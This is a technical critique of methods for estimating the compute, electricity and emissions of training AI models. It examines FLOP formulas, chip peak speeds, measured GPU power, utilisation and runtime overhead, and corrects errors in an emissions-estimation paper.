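They set α, the compute used by a frozen parameter as a fraction of that used by a trained one, between 0.2 and 0.5 and describe the range as empirical. This range looks too low. A frozen parameter still uses 2 FLOP per token in the forward pass. If there are adapters throughout the model, as there usually are with LoRA, passing the error signal back through the frozen layers uses another 2. Freezing saves only the 2 FLOP needed to calculate the parameter's update. A frozen parameter therefore uses 4 FLOP where a trained one uses 6, so α should be about 0.67.

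| What a frozen parameter does | FLOP per token | α |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 2 | 0.33 |
| Forward pass and passing the error signal back | 4 | 0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues' lower value | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Wang and colleagues' upper value | 3 | 0.5 |

An α of 0.33 is right if the only trainable parameters are at the output end of the model, because the error signal then doesn't pass back through the frozen layers. An α of 0.2 is too low to cover even the forward pass, so it could be right only if the developer ran the frozen layers once, saved their output and reused it.

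Fully fine-tuning a hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If only 20 million adapter parameters are trained, counting four of the six FLOP per model parameter per token gives 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Wang and colleagues' range gives about 0.85 to 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The estimates for image and multimodal models exclude adapter training, on the grounds that it needs orders of magnitude less compute than full pretraining or fine-tuning. The comparison with pretraining is reasonable, because pretraining uses far more data. But adapter training uses only about a third less compute than full fine-tuning on the same data, and its larger benefit is lower memory use.

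### Image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Wang and colleagues count its multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each a multiplication followed by an addition, for one image:

MACs = height × width × channels × d + L × [(4 + 2r) × n × d² + 2 × n² × d]

Here d is the width of the model, L the number of layers, n the number of patches plus one, and r the ratio between the widths of two parts of each layer. A MAC is two operations, and the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes 2 × 3 = 6 FLOP for each MAC in the forward pass.

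For example, the common ViT-Base model splits 224 × 224-pixel colour images into 16-pixel patches, so n is 197. With d = 768, L = 12 and r = 4, one image takes 17.6 billion MACs, or 105 billion FLOP in training. Showing the model a billion images would take about 1.05 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/3,000 of GPT-3's compute. The 6ND rule, with 86 million parameters and 197 tokens per image, gives a training figure per image within about 4% of the one above.

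CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, have an image branch and a text branch. Wang and colleagues add 10% to the image branch's compute to account for the text branch. This suits versions with a large image branch, but in the original CLIP with 32-pixel patches, the same formula puts the text branch's compute at about two-thirds of the image branch's. *ScAn-Bench* instead measures the forward pass of its CLIP models with a software counter. It also reports that a standard method for predicting the best model size works for language models but fails for CLIP, because the method relies on 6ND.

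Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. To estimate their training compute, Wang and colleagues multiply the MACs in one step by 6 and by the number of training images shown. Their main text mentions summing over the steps, but the appendix uses a single step. This is correct for training, which normally uses one randomly chosen noise level each time an image is shown. Counting all the steps needed to generate a picture would multiply the estimate by ten or more.

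### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers to problems, receives a score for each and learns to produce more of the successful ones. The model itself generates most of the tokens that matter for estimating the compute used in this stage.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, break down the cost per parameter for each token:

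| Step | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|
| Generate the answer | 2 |
| Score it with a reference model | 2 |
| Update the model | 6 |
| **Total** | **10** |

The reference model is a fixed copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point. Some methods don't use one, which reduces the total to 8. The token count includes both the prompt and the answer. Developers usually generate several answers to each prompt, and Shen and colleagues generated eight.

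Suppose a developer gives a 70-billion-parameter model a million problems and generates eight answers to each, averaging 5,000 tokens per answer including the prompt. Those 40 billion tokens would take 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4% of the compute used to pretrain Apertus 70B. Matching that pretraining compute would take over 9 trillion tokens.

The figure of 8 to 10 depends on the method. Grading the answers with a separate model adds 2 FLOP for each of that model's parameters, and each further update on the same answers adds another 6 for each parameter of the model being trained. Generating answers also tends to have low hardware utilisation, so electricity use can be higher than an estimate based on FLOP alone.

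Shen and colleagues trained small chess models, with up to a billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. These percentages may not carry over to large language models, but if reinforcement learning took 32% of the compute, an outsider who counted only pretraining would need to multiply the result by almost 1.5 to get the total.

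This makes the total compute used by closed developers harder to estimate. An outsider once needed little more than a guess at the model's size and the amount of text in its training data. Now the outsider also needs the number of problems, the number of answers generated for each, including discarded ones, and the length of those answers, which can change during training. None of these numbers can be worked out from the finished model, and there is no public dataset whose size would limit them.

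### When the number of tokens is unknown

If a developer names the training data, its size multiplied by the number of passes through it gives the tokens. Otherwise, they may be recoverable from the training settings:

tokens = training steps × tokens per step

The batch size, or number of tokens per step, often changes during a run, so multiplying the total steps by the final batch size can give the wrong token count. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list both steps and tokens at several points in the training of Apertus 70B. By step 1,062,328, the model had processed 13.4 trillion tokens, but this method, using the final batch size of 16.8 million tokens, gives 17.8 trillion, a third too many. The estimate is too high because the batch size averaged only about 9 million tokens during the first 570,000 steps.

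Wang and colleagues calculate the batch size in tokens by multiplying the number of devices, the number of sequences each device processes at a time, the average sequence length and the number of processing rounds before each update. This works if every device holds a full copy of the model. But developers split large models across devices, and if eight devices share one copy, the formula gives a batch size eight times too large.

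Another method estimates the number of training tokens by multiplying processing speed by GPU-hours. Apertus 70B trained at 723 tokens per second per GPU at full scale, and its main run used about 6 million GPU-hours. This gives 15.6 trillion tokens, about 4% more than the reported 15 trillion.

Few developers publish tokens per second, but an estimator can calculate compute directly by multiplying accelerator-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research group Epoch AI, gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs. It uses the example of OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, which took about 2,500 V100-days to train. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s per V100 and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

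OpenAI didn't state the numerical precision, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic. If the training used 32-bit arithmetic instead, the estimate would fall to about an eighth, because the V100's peak speed is lower by that factor.

Two models with known compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Apertus, provide a rough check of the method. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on H100s and Apertus on similar GPUs, both with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per GPU.

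| Model | GPU-hours | Estimate at 30–50% utilisation | Reported compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.3–5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Apertus 70B | 6 million | 0.64–1.07 × 10²⁵ | 0.67 × 10²⁵ |

Both reported values fall inside the range but near its lower end. Assuming 40% would overstate Llama's compute by 16% and Apertus's by 27%.

Estimating emissions does not require this calculation, however, when the accelerator-hours are known. Multiplying those hours by power gives the energy use directly, without a guess about utilisation. Compute is then needed only to compare emissions per FLOP.

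Epoch AI labels its compute figures "Confident" if they are accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" if within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30. It defined these ranges as 90% confidence intervals in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. If a "Confident" figure is 10²⁴ FLOP, the actual compute could therefore be anywhere from 3.3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the emissions estimate would have at least the same ninefold spread. For a "Speculative" figure, the top of the range is 900 times the bottom.

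The estimate is weakest when only the number of parameters is known. One option is to assume 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called the Chinchilla rule, after the DeepMind study that found it made the best use of a fixed compute budget. Compute is then 120 times the square of the parameter count. The table compares this guess with 6ND calculated from the real token counts.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | 6ND with real tokens | Guess from parameters | Guess ÷ 6ND |
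|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| Apertus 70B | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.09 |
| Apertus 8B | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 0.01 |

Compute estimated from the Chinchilla rule is 12 times too high for GPT-3 and 94 times too low for the smaller Apertus model. Developers now often train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Both Apertus models were trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, so the larger one used about 9 times as much compute as the smaller, not 77 times as the rule implies. Wang and colleagues fit a regression of emissions on parameter counts instead of using a fixed ratio, but this also works only if a new model was trained on about as much data as others of its size.

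## How much electricity does an accelerator use per operation?

The energy a chip uses per operation is its power divided by the speed it reaches, or P / (θ × u) in the formula. At one picojoule per FLOP, 10²¹ FLOP use 278 kWh.

The V100s that trained GPT-3 were each rated at 300 watts and averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, which works out to 12.2 picojoules per FLOP. The H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B were each rated at 700 watts and ran at about 41% of their peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, which works out to 1.7 picojoules per FLOP, about a seventh as much. The H100's higher peak speed per rated watt accounts for a factor of 3.4 of this improvement, and the doubling of utilisation accounts for the rest.

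Nvidia's GB200 chip belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200s. The chip's power limit can be set as high as 1,200 watts, but Meta planned for 960 so that it could fit more chips into the same building. At 960 watts, Meta expected each GB200 to do 2.4 times the work of an H100 in pretraining. If the H100 runs at the speed it reached for Llama 3.1 405B, the GB200 uses about 1.0 picojoule per FLOP. This value is less certain than the others because the factor of 2.4 comes from Meta's planning projections.

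| Chip | Power used | Speed reached (trillion FLOP/s) | Picojoules per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (GPT-3) | 300 W | 24.6 | 12.2 |
| A100 (Wang and colleagues' defaults) | 400 W | 109 | 3.7 |
| H100 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 700 W | 405 | 1.7 |
| GB200 (Meta's projection) | 960 W | 973 | 1.0 |

Other Blackwell chips have different power ratings. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) lists 1,000 watts for the B200 and 1,100 for the B300, so an estimator who knows only that the chips were Blackwells does not know which power to use.

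Two older training runs, for LaMDA and GPT-3, show how much utilisation matters when the chips are similar. Google trained LaMDA on TPU v3 chips with a peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s, almost the same as the 125 trillion of the V100s used for GPT-3. *LaMDA* (2022) uses an average power of 289 watts per chip, taken from measurements on an earlier Google model. The figure for GPT-3 is 330 watts, and both figures include each chip's share of the server. LaMDA's utilisation was 56.5% and GPT-3's was about 20%, so LaMDA used 4.2 picojoules per FLOP and GPT-3 used 13.4.

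### Which peak speed to use

A chip has a different peak speed for each number precision (how many bits it uses to store a number), and using the wrong peak can halve or double the estimate. Most large models train mainly in BF16, a 16-bit format. TF32 is a slower Nvidia format with more precision. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) gives the A100's peaks, taken from Nvidia's data sheet, as 312 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 156 trillion in TF32.

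The main text of *Hugging Carbon* mislabels the 312 trillion operations per second as TF32. The paper's appendix correctly describes its speeds as 16-bit, so the error does not affect estimates for models trained in BF16. But anyone who relied on the label for a TF32 run would assume twice the available speed.

Sparsity causes another error of the same size. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half of the multiplications if two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, and Nvidia often advertises the doubled speed. Ordinary training does not meet this condition. For the H100 in BF16, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity, but the usable (dense) peak is 989 trillion.

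This probably explains one entry in Wang and colleagues' hardware table. They give the A40, an older Nvidia chip, a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s. That is Nvidia's figure with sparsity, and the dense peak is about 150 trillion. The entry also looks wrong beside Enskat and Wiesner's 181 trillion for the L40, the A40's successor. Three further entries are lower than the makers' figures:

| Chip | Peak in *Hugging Carbon* | Maker's dense 16-bit peak | Resulting energy per FLOP |
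|---|---|---|---|
| A40 | 300 trillion | 150 trillion | half the correct value |
| H800 | 800 trillion | 989 trillion | 1.2 times too high |
| TPU v5e | 80 trillion | 197 trillion | 2.5 times too high |
| TPU v5p | 290 trillion | 459 trillion | 1.6 times too high |

The last column assumes that the table's power and utilisation figures are correct. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in its server form. It matters more than the other three because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers trained large models on it. The table's A100, H100, V100 and L4 entries closely match the manufacturers' figures.

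Training in FP8, an 8-bit format, can also cause confusion about utilisation, because the H100's dense peak in FP8 is twice its BF16 peak. DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in V3. If a chip averages 400 trillion FLOP/s in such a run, its utilisation is 40% measured against the BF16 peak or 20% measured against the FP8 peak. Either figure gives the right energy when used with its matching peak, but combining 40% with the FP8 peak would halve the energy estimate. Lower precision also doesn't always save energy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a study of running finished models, found that FP8's extra operations and low utilisation offset the savings when the chip handled only a few requests at a time.

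Some methods avoid choosing a utilisation. *How Green Can AI Be?* (2024) divides a model's FLOP by the highest of the chip's listed peaks, which alone would make every run look far too short. It then fits a line relating these times to the GPU-hours that other developers had reported, and uses the line to correct the times. This works on average, but it applies the same correction to well-run and badly run training jobs.

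### Measured power and the maker's rating

The 433 MWh figure for BLOOM's training energy can't be used to compare real power with the rating, because it equals 1.08 million GPU-hours multiplied by the A100's rated 400 watts, although Wang and colleagues describe BLOOM's energy as coming from internal logs.

The best public measurements for a large run come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) sampled the power draw of each H100 more than once a second. During pretraining, the GPUs averaged 620–649 watts, or 89–93% of their 700-watt rating. Using the rating would have overstated the GPUs' energy use by only 8–13%.

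Measurements of whole servers give a lower percentage. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) tested a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Nvidia rates the server at 10.2 kW.

| Workload | GPU busy time | Median server power |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | – | 1.86 kW |
| Image classifier, 512 images per step | 36% | 4.68 kW |
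| Image classifier, 4,096 images per step | 77% | 6.26 kW |
| Language model with 13 billion parameters | 93% | 7.92 kW |
| Stress test of GPUs and CPUs | 100% | 8.43 kW |

Even in the stress test, the server drew 17% less power than its rating. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined these results with benchmark runs on up to 64 servers. A benchmark based on GPT-3 averaged 7.67 kW per server on 64 servers, and no workload averaged more than about 76% of the rating. Estimates based on the server's rating had errors of 27–37%, while a model that predicted power from the amount of computation had an average error of 11.4%.

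The server results are consistent with those from Olmo 3, because a server can run at about three-quarters of its rating while its GPUs run close to theirs. The eight GPUs account for 5.6 kW of the server's rating, and the remaining 4.6 kW is an allowance for processors, memory, fans and network cards. If the GPUs in the language-model test had drawn their full 5.6 kW, everything else would have used 2.3 kW, about half of its allowance.

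Epoch AI assumes that average power during training is about three-quarters of peak. It applies this fraction to the combined power of the GPUs and the hardware around them, where it agrees with the server measurements. Applying it to the H100 alone gives 525 watts, about a fifth less than the Olmo 3 GPUs drew in pretraining.

A GPU can also draw more than its rated power. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports on two clusters whose GPUs were rated at 400 watts. At any time, 22% of the GPUs in one cluster and 12.5% in the other were drawing more than that, and some reached 600 watts. About 30% were idle, so the average for a whole cluster is a poor guide to the power a chip draws while training a model.

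On newer chips, the operator's power limit may be more informative than the chip's rating. After testing real workloads, Meta raised the limit on its GB200s from 960 to 1,020 watts. Using the full 1,200-watt rating would therefore overstate their power by at least 18%. Operators would accept a lower limit because it reduces power more than performance. Ardestani and colleagues projected that going from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut power by 17% but performance by only 5%.

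### How far power falls when utilisation falls

*Where Do the Joules Go?* separates static power, which a chip draws whenever it is on, from dynamic power, which rises with activity. When a chip works more slowly, it draws static power for longer, so each operation uses more energy.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an unused H100 draws 72.5 watts, about a tenth of its rating. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, found that opening a program on the GPU adds 26 to 67 watts, depending on the chip, because the clock then stays at full speed even when the program is doing nothing. The amount of data in the chip's memory made no measurable difference.

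Enskat and Wiesner measured how much power GPUs draw between idle and full load. They trained small language models on six types of GPU, one chip at a time, and varied the precision, the input length and the number of examples processed together. On the A100, processing 128 examples at a time instead of one raised utilisation from 0.4% to 28%, a factor of 70, but raised power only from 189 to 307 watts. If power were proportional to utilisation, the chip would have drawn about 4 watts at the lower setting.

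Within the tested range, each additional percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts on the A100. The middle columns below extend that line from the average at 128 examples. The last two columns use simpler assumptions. The first holds power constant at 400 watts, and the second makes it proportional to utilisation, as in Wang and colleagues' Equation 4.

| Utilisation | Power on the line | pJ per FLOP | pJ at constant 400 W | pJ if proportional |
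|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 226 W | 7.2 | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 271 W | 4.3 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 360 W | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

Halving utilisation from 40% to 20% therefore cuts power by about a quarter and raises the energy per operation by half. Assuming that power stays constant overestimates energy use at low utilisation but is close at 40%, while assuming that power is proportional to utilisation gives less than half the right value even at 40%. The line is only a rough guide. Its typical error on the A100 was 11%, and its values at 40% lie above the averages in the tests. A single chip also does not have to wait for others, as chips in a multi-chip training run do.

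Latif and colleagues measured the same effect in a whole server while training an image classifier. Training with 512 images per step instead of 4,096 drew a quarter less power but took five times as long, so it used 123 kWh instead of 30 kWh for the same number of passes through the same data.

### Waiting for other chips

A chip saves little power while it waits for results from other chips. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports training a weather model on 4, 16 and 32 GPUs. Dividing energy by GPU-hours gives the average power:

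| Chip | Number | GPU-hours | Energy | Average power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4 | 560 | 121 kWh | 216 W |
| A100 | 32 | 909 | 176 kWh | 193 W |
| H100 | 4 | 421 | 116 kWh | 274 W |
| H100 | 32 | 663 | 174 kWh | 263 W |

On the H100, going from 4 to 32 chips raised GPU-hours by 57% while power per chip fell by only 4%, so energy rose by 51%. The larger runs also used bigger batches, so communication may not explain the whole increase. The table also shows that the H100 used almost as much energy as the A100 for this job, although its energy per FLOP at peak speed is about 45% lower. Most of the H100's additional speed went unused in training the weather model.

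Developers try to have chips calculate while they exchange data. This raises utilisation, but doing both at once can also raise power draw. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) found peak power up to 25% higher with this overlap than without it.

When communication interrupts the calculations, thousands of chips cut their power at the same moment, and the swings can damage electrical equipment or disturb the grid. Meta fills the gaps with dummy calculations, which can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200. These use electricity but do not count towards utilisation, because they contribute nothing to the model. In a cluster that runs such software, power therefore barely falls when useful work stops.

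A GPU's power falls further during longer stalls. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) covers 31 days on an academic cluster, where training jobs spent 13% of their running time loaded but inactive. That time accounted for 6% of the jobs' energy, so inactive GPUs drew a little over 40% of the power they drew when working.

### Generating answers in reinforcement learning

Power use tracks computation less closely during text generation than during any other part of training. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. Memory speed limits generation speed, so most of the arithmetic circuits are idle while the memory system is heavily used.

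During the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, one group of GPUs generated answers and another updated the model. The updating GPUs spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers and averaged 212 watts each. Morrison and colleagues estimated that the generating GPUs drew about 600 watts each, but did not measure it.

The model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens in this stage. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating them took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, spread over 68,500 GPU-hours. That is a utilisation of 0.5% and an energy use of about 124 picojoules per FLOP, nearly 60 times the value for pretraining. If the developers discarded some of the answers, the GPUs generated more tokens and utilisation was higher, but discarding four of every five would have raised it to only about 2.5%.

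Generation and updating together used about 46,900 kWh at the GPUs. Applying the pretraining value of 2.1 picojoules per FLOP to the same computation would give 2,800 kWh, about a seventeenth of that. The error is small in absolute terms for this model because reinforcement learning used only 7% as much GPU energy as pretraining. It would matter far more for a developer that uses a third of its compute for reinforcement learning. An estimate for that developer would need separate values for pretraining, generation and updating, or would need to be based on GPU-hours.

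### Utilisation in recent runs

Published utilisation figures are usually measured while training is running normally. Utilisation calculated from a model's total FLOP and all its GPU-hours is lower, because those hours include time lost to crashes, restarts and other causes. For Llama 3.1 405B, the reported range is 38–43%, and the value over all GPU-hours is 35%.

| Model | Chip | Utilisation over all GPU-hours |
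|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 35% |
| Apertus 70B | similar to the H100 | 32% |
| Olmo 3 32B | H100 | 31% |
| Olmo 3 7B | H100 | 30% |

The Olmo 3 values use the 6ND rule, so the true values are slightly higher. Anyone who uses a value from this table should set the runtime factor A to 1, because the table already includes the lost time.

All four are lower than LaMDA's 56.5% in 2022, even though the chips are much faster. Faster arithmetic makes communication a larger share of the total time. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) finds that this problem grows with the number of chips and with each new hardware generation.

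Mixture-of-experts models usually have lower utilisation than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Wang and colleagues cite a slowdown from 160 to 115 trillion FLOP/s on A100s, which is a fall from 51% to 37% of peak. Another study they cite found utilisation below 10% in some cases. At a constant 400 watts, a fall from 51% to 10% would raise energy per FLOP fivefold.

### When the chip is unknown

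If a developer says only that it used GPUs, Wang and colleagues assume an A100 at 400 watts and a utilisation of 0.30–0.35. This gives 3.7 to 4.3 picojoules per FLOP. The choice between 0.35 and 0.45, their value for the H100, changes the energy by 29% on the same chip. Getting the chip wrong usually matters more:

| Actual run | Actual pJ per FLOP | Error from the A100 default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on V100s | 12.2 | about 3 times too low |
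| Olmo 3 32B on H100s | 2.1 | 1.7 to 2 times too high |
| GB200 at Meta's projected speed | 1.0 | about 4 times too high |

The default suits models from around 2021 to 2023, when the A100 was the standard chip for large training runs. It increasingly overstates the energy used to train newer models. A model's release date can therefore improve the estimate even when the developer does not name its hardware.

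Energy per operation remains uncertain even when the chip is known. Wang and colleagues' defaults for the H100, 600 watts and 45% utilisation, give 1.35 picojoules per FLOP. Olmo 3 32B's training drew 649 watts per GPU at 31% utilisation, so the defaults would understate its GPU energy by 37%. Values of 650 watts and 33% fit the recent H100 runs better and give 2.0 picojoules per FLOP. These values are based on a handful of dense models from developers that publish their GPU-hours, and closed laboratories may be more or less efficient.

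## Which extra running time should be counted?

The runtime amplification factor, A, should include only the time that utilisation leaves out. Published utilisation is usually measured over a training step, in which the chips process a batch of data, exchange results and update the model. Anything that lengthens the step lowers utilisation. Time lost between steps, or spent repeating them, doesn't affect utilisation, so it belongs in A.

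| Cause of delay | Where to count it |
|---|---|
| Chips exchange results during a step | Utilisation |
| Chips wait for others that hold earlier or later layers | Utilisation |
| Start-up, crashes and restarts | A |
| Steps repeated after a crash | A |
| Pauses between steps to save the model | A |
| Queueing for a shared cluster | Neither |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | Neither (outside the run) |

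The chips work in lockstep, so one failure usually stops them all. Developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and after a crash they reload the latest one and repeat the training steps run since it was saved.

Developers normally publish 1 / A, the share of elapsed time that was productive, under names such as "effective training time" or "goodput". *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives the example of a system that spends 10% of its time recovering from failures. Its goodput is 0.9 times its normal speed, so A is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11.

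Definitions of productive time vary slightly. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting training time, treats start-up, fault recovery and checkpoint saving as lost time and leaves out queueing. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) also counts replayed training as lost. This is the right choice for estimating emissions because repeated steps use electricity without adding to F.

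It is also right to leave out queueing time. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the developers of this family of open language models had to requeue after each interruption once their cluster had opened to other users. While they waited, other people's jobs could use the machines. An estimator should therefore calculate A from accelerator-hours, not calendar time.

### Counting the same delay twice

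Llama 3.1 405B ran at about 41% utilisation per step and 35% over all its GPU-hours. Dividing 41% by 35% gives an A of about 1.17. An estimator can use 41% with an A of 1.17, or 35% with an A of 1. Using 35% with an A of 1.17 would make the estimate 17% too high.

The value of 1.17 is approximate. Meta's utilisation range of 38–43% per step gives an A between 1.09 and 1.23, while its statement that effective training time exceeded 90% implies an A below 1.11. The two are consistent if average utilisation was near 38%.

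Including communication in A causes a larger error. Wang and colleagues introduce A as an allowance for restarts, debugging and warm-up, which fits the strict definition. But a formula in their appendix on uncertainty divides by utilisation and also multiplies by an A "capturing communication, I/O, and other overheads".

Suppose communication took up 30% of each step in the Llama run. The chips would have reached 59% utilisation without it, so the measured 41% already includes the delay. At 41%, the model's compute takes 26.0 million GPU-hours, and an A of 1.17 raises this to 30.5 million, close to the 30.84 million that Meta counted. Including communication in A as well would multiply the total by another 1 / 0.7, giving 43.6 million GPU-hours, 41% more than Meta's count. Wang and colleagues don't report a value for A, so readers can't tell whether their estimates count communication twice.

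Whether A should include the time lost to slow machines depends on how utilisation was measured. A faulty chip that keeps working at reduced speed makes every other chip wait, which lengthens each step. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026), an analysis of a cluster with 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, cites a study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had such slowdowns and finished 35% late on average. A utilisation figure averaged over all steps already includes this loss, but A has to be higher if the figure comes from a period when everything ran well.

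### How much time large runs lose

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to settings and data. It traced about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Since less than 10% of the time was unproductive, each interruption wasted less than 17 minutes on average. Automation handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant manual work.

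The training logbook for Meta's earlier OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, records over 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 A100s, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). That is about six times Llama 3's rate of unexpected interruptions per chip per day. However, the number of interruptions alone isn't enough to calculate A, because a restart can take minutes or hours.

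More recent reports give the productive share directly:

| Run | Chips | Productive time | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 GPUs | up to 97% | 1.03 |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% | 1.03–1.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93.4% | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 16,384 GPUs | over 90% | under 1.11 |
| Beam | 6,144 GPUs | 77% | 1.30 |

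The ByteDance figure comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and the figure for Meta's recurring job comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Both papers present systems for keeping training running, so their results probably show what well-equipped developers can achieve rather than what is typical. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a much lower productive share from Meta, 60% for jobs on 8,192 GPUs, which makes A 1.67. Meta's later job used four times as many chips and lost far less time, so the number of chips does not predict A well.

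Some time is lost to deliberate restarts rather than faults. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data on ByteDance's platform over three months, 17% of all incidents. After such a restart, engineers sometimes go back several steps to check that the new code gives the same results.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, but about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging. Excluding those steps lowers the productive share to 89% and raises A from 1.07 to 1.12.

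The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes 21.9 days of pretraining on Nvidia GB300 GPUs for Beam, an open model from the American company Reflection. For 1.7 of those days the cluster was doing other work, which should not count towards Beam's emissions. Excluding those 1.7 days raises the productive share from 77% to 83% and lowers A from 1.30 to 1.20.

The run recovered from interruptions 103 times. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but the average time lost per recovery was about 47 minutes. The average was higher because of repeated steps and some much longer outages, including power failures that stopped every machine.

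After training resumed, the GPUs typically needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed. Reflection measured a utilisation of 21% in steady operation and 18% averaged over all steps, including these slow periods. An A of 1.20 is therefore right only with the 18% figure. With the 21% figure, A rises to 1.40 because it has to cover the slow periods too.

Reflection later fixed many of the causes, and the productive share reached 92% over the last fifth of the steps, so A can change considerably within a single run.

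Very large clusters could lose much more time. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, and they measured restarts of up to ten minutes at about that scale. If every restart took ten minutes, eight minutes in every 18 would be productive, or 44%, and A would be 2.25. Their new method restarts only the group of chips with the fault while the others continue, which raises the productive share to 80% and lowers A to 1.25.

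The 44% may be too pessimistic. Their 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would have an interruption about every 50 minutes. Ten-minute restarts would then leave 80% of the time productive even without the new method.

For a large run by an experienced developer, an A of 1.1 to 1.2 is a reasonable assumption when utilisation describes normal steps. The formula then slightly overstates the electricity used, because it assumes that chips draw full power throughout the lost time. Chips that are repeating steps do, but waiting chips draw less. If waiting chips draw 40% of their working power, as loaded but inactive GPUs did on one academic cluster, an A of 1.17 adds 7% to 17% to the energy, depending on how much of the lost time was spent repeating steps.

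Spare machines partly offset this. The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* kept three of its 63 servers in reserve, and any electricity they used while idle would not appear in the training job's GPU-hours.

### The correction for mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models often need more communication than ordinary models because their experts sit on different chips. Wang and colleagues multiply these models' compute by 1.5. They base this figure on four studies, from which they conclude that a realistic correction factor is between 1.4 and 2.0.

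In one study, exchanging tokens between chips took 34.1% of each step, and in another, communication took 32% of total training time. Removing that time would make training 1.52 and 1.47 times as fast, respectively, which is close to the chosen correction. But ordinary models also spend time communicating, so the extra delay caused by the experts must be smaller than these figures suggest. The first study's often-quoted maximum of 74.9% applies to a single layer and is a poor guide to a whole step.

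Direct comparisons of speed are more useful. Wang and colleagues cite slowdowns of 1.39 and 1.16 times, both below 1.5. Only the worst cases, with utilisation under 10%, would need a much larger correction.

All of these losses occur within training steps and would occur even in a run that never crashed, so they belong in utilisation, not in A. If a developer publishes the utilisation of its mixture-of-experts model, the estimate needs no further correction. If the estimator has only a default utilisation for ordinary models, dividing it by 1.5 is a rough but defensible adjustment. This would lower Wang and colleagues' H100 value from 45% to 30%.

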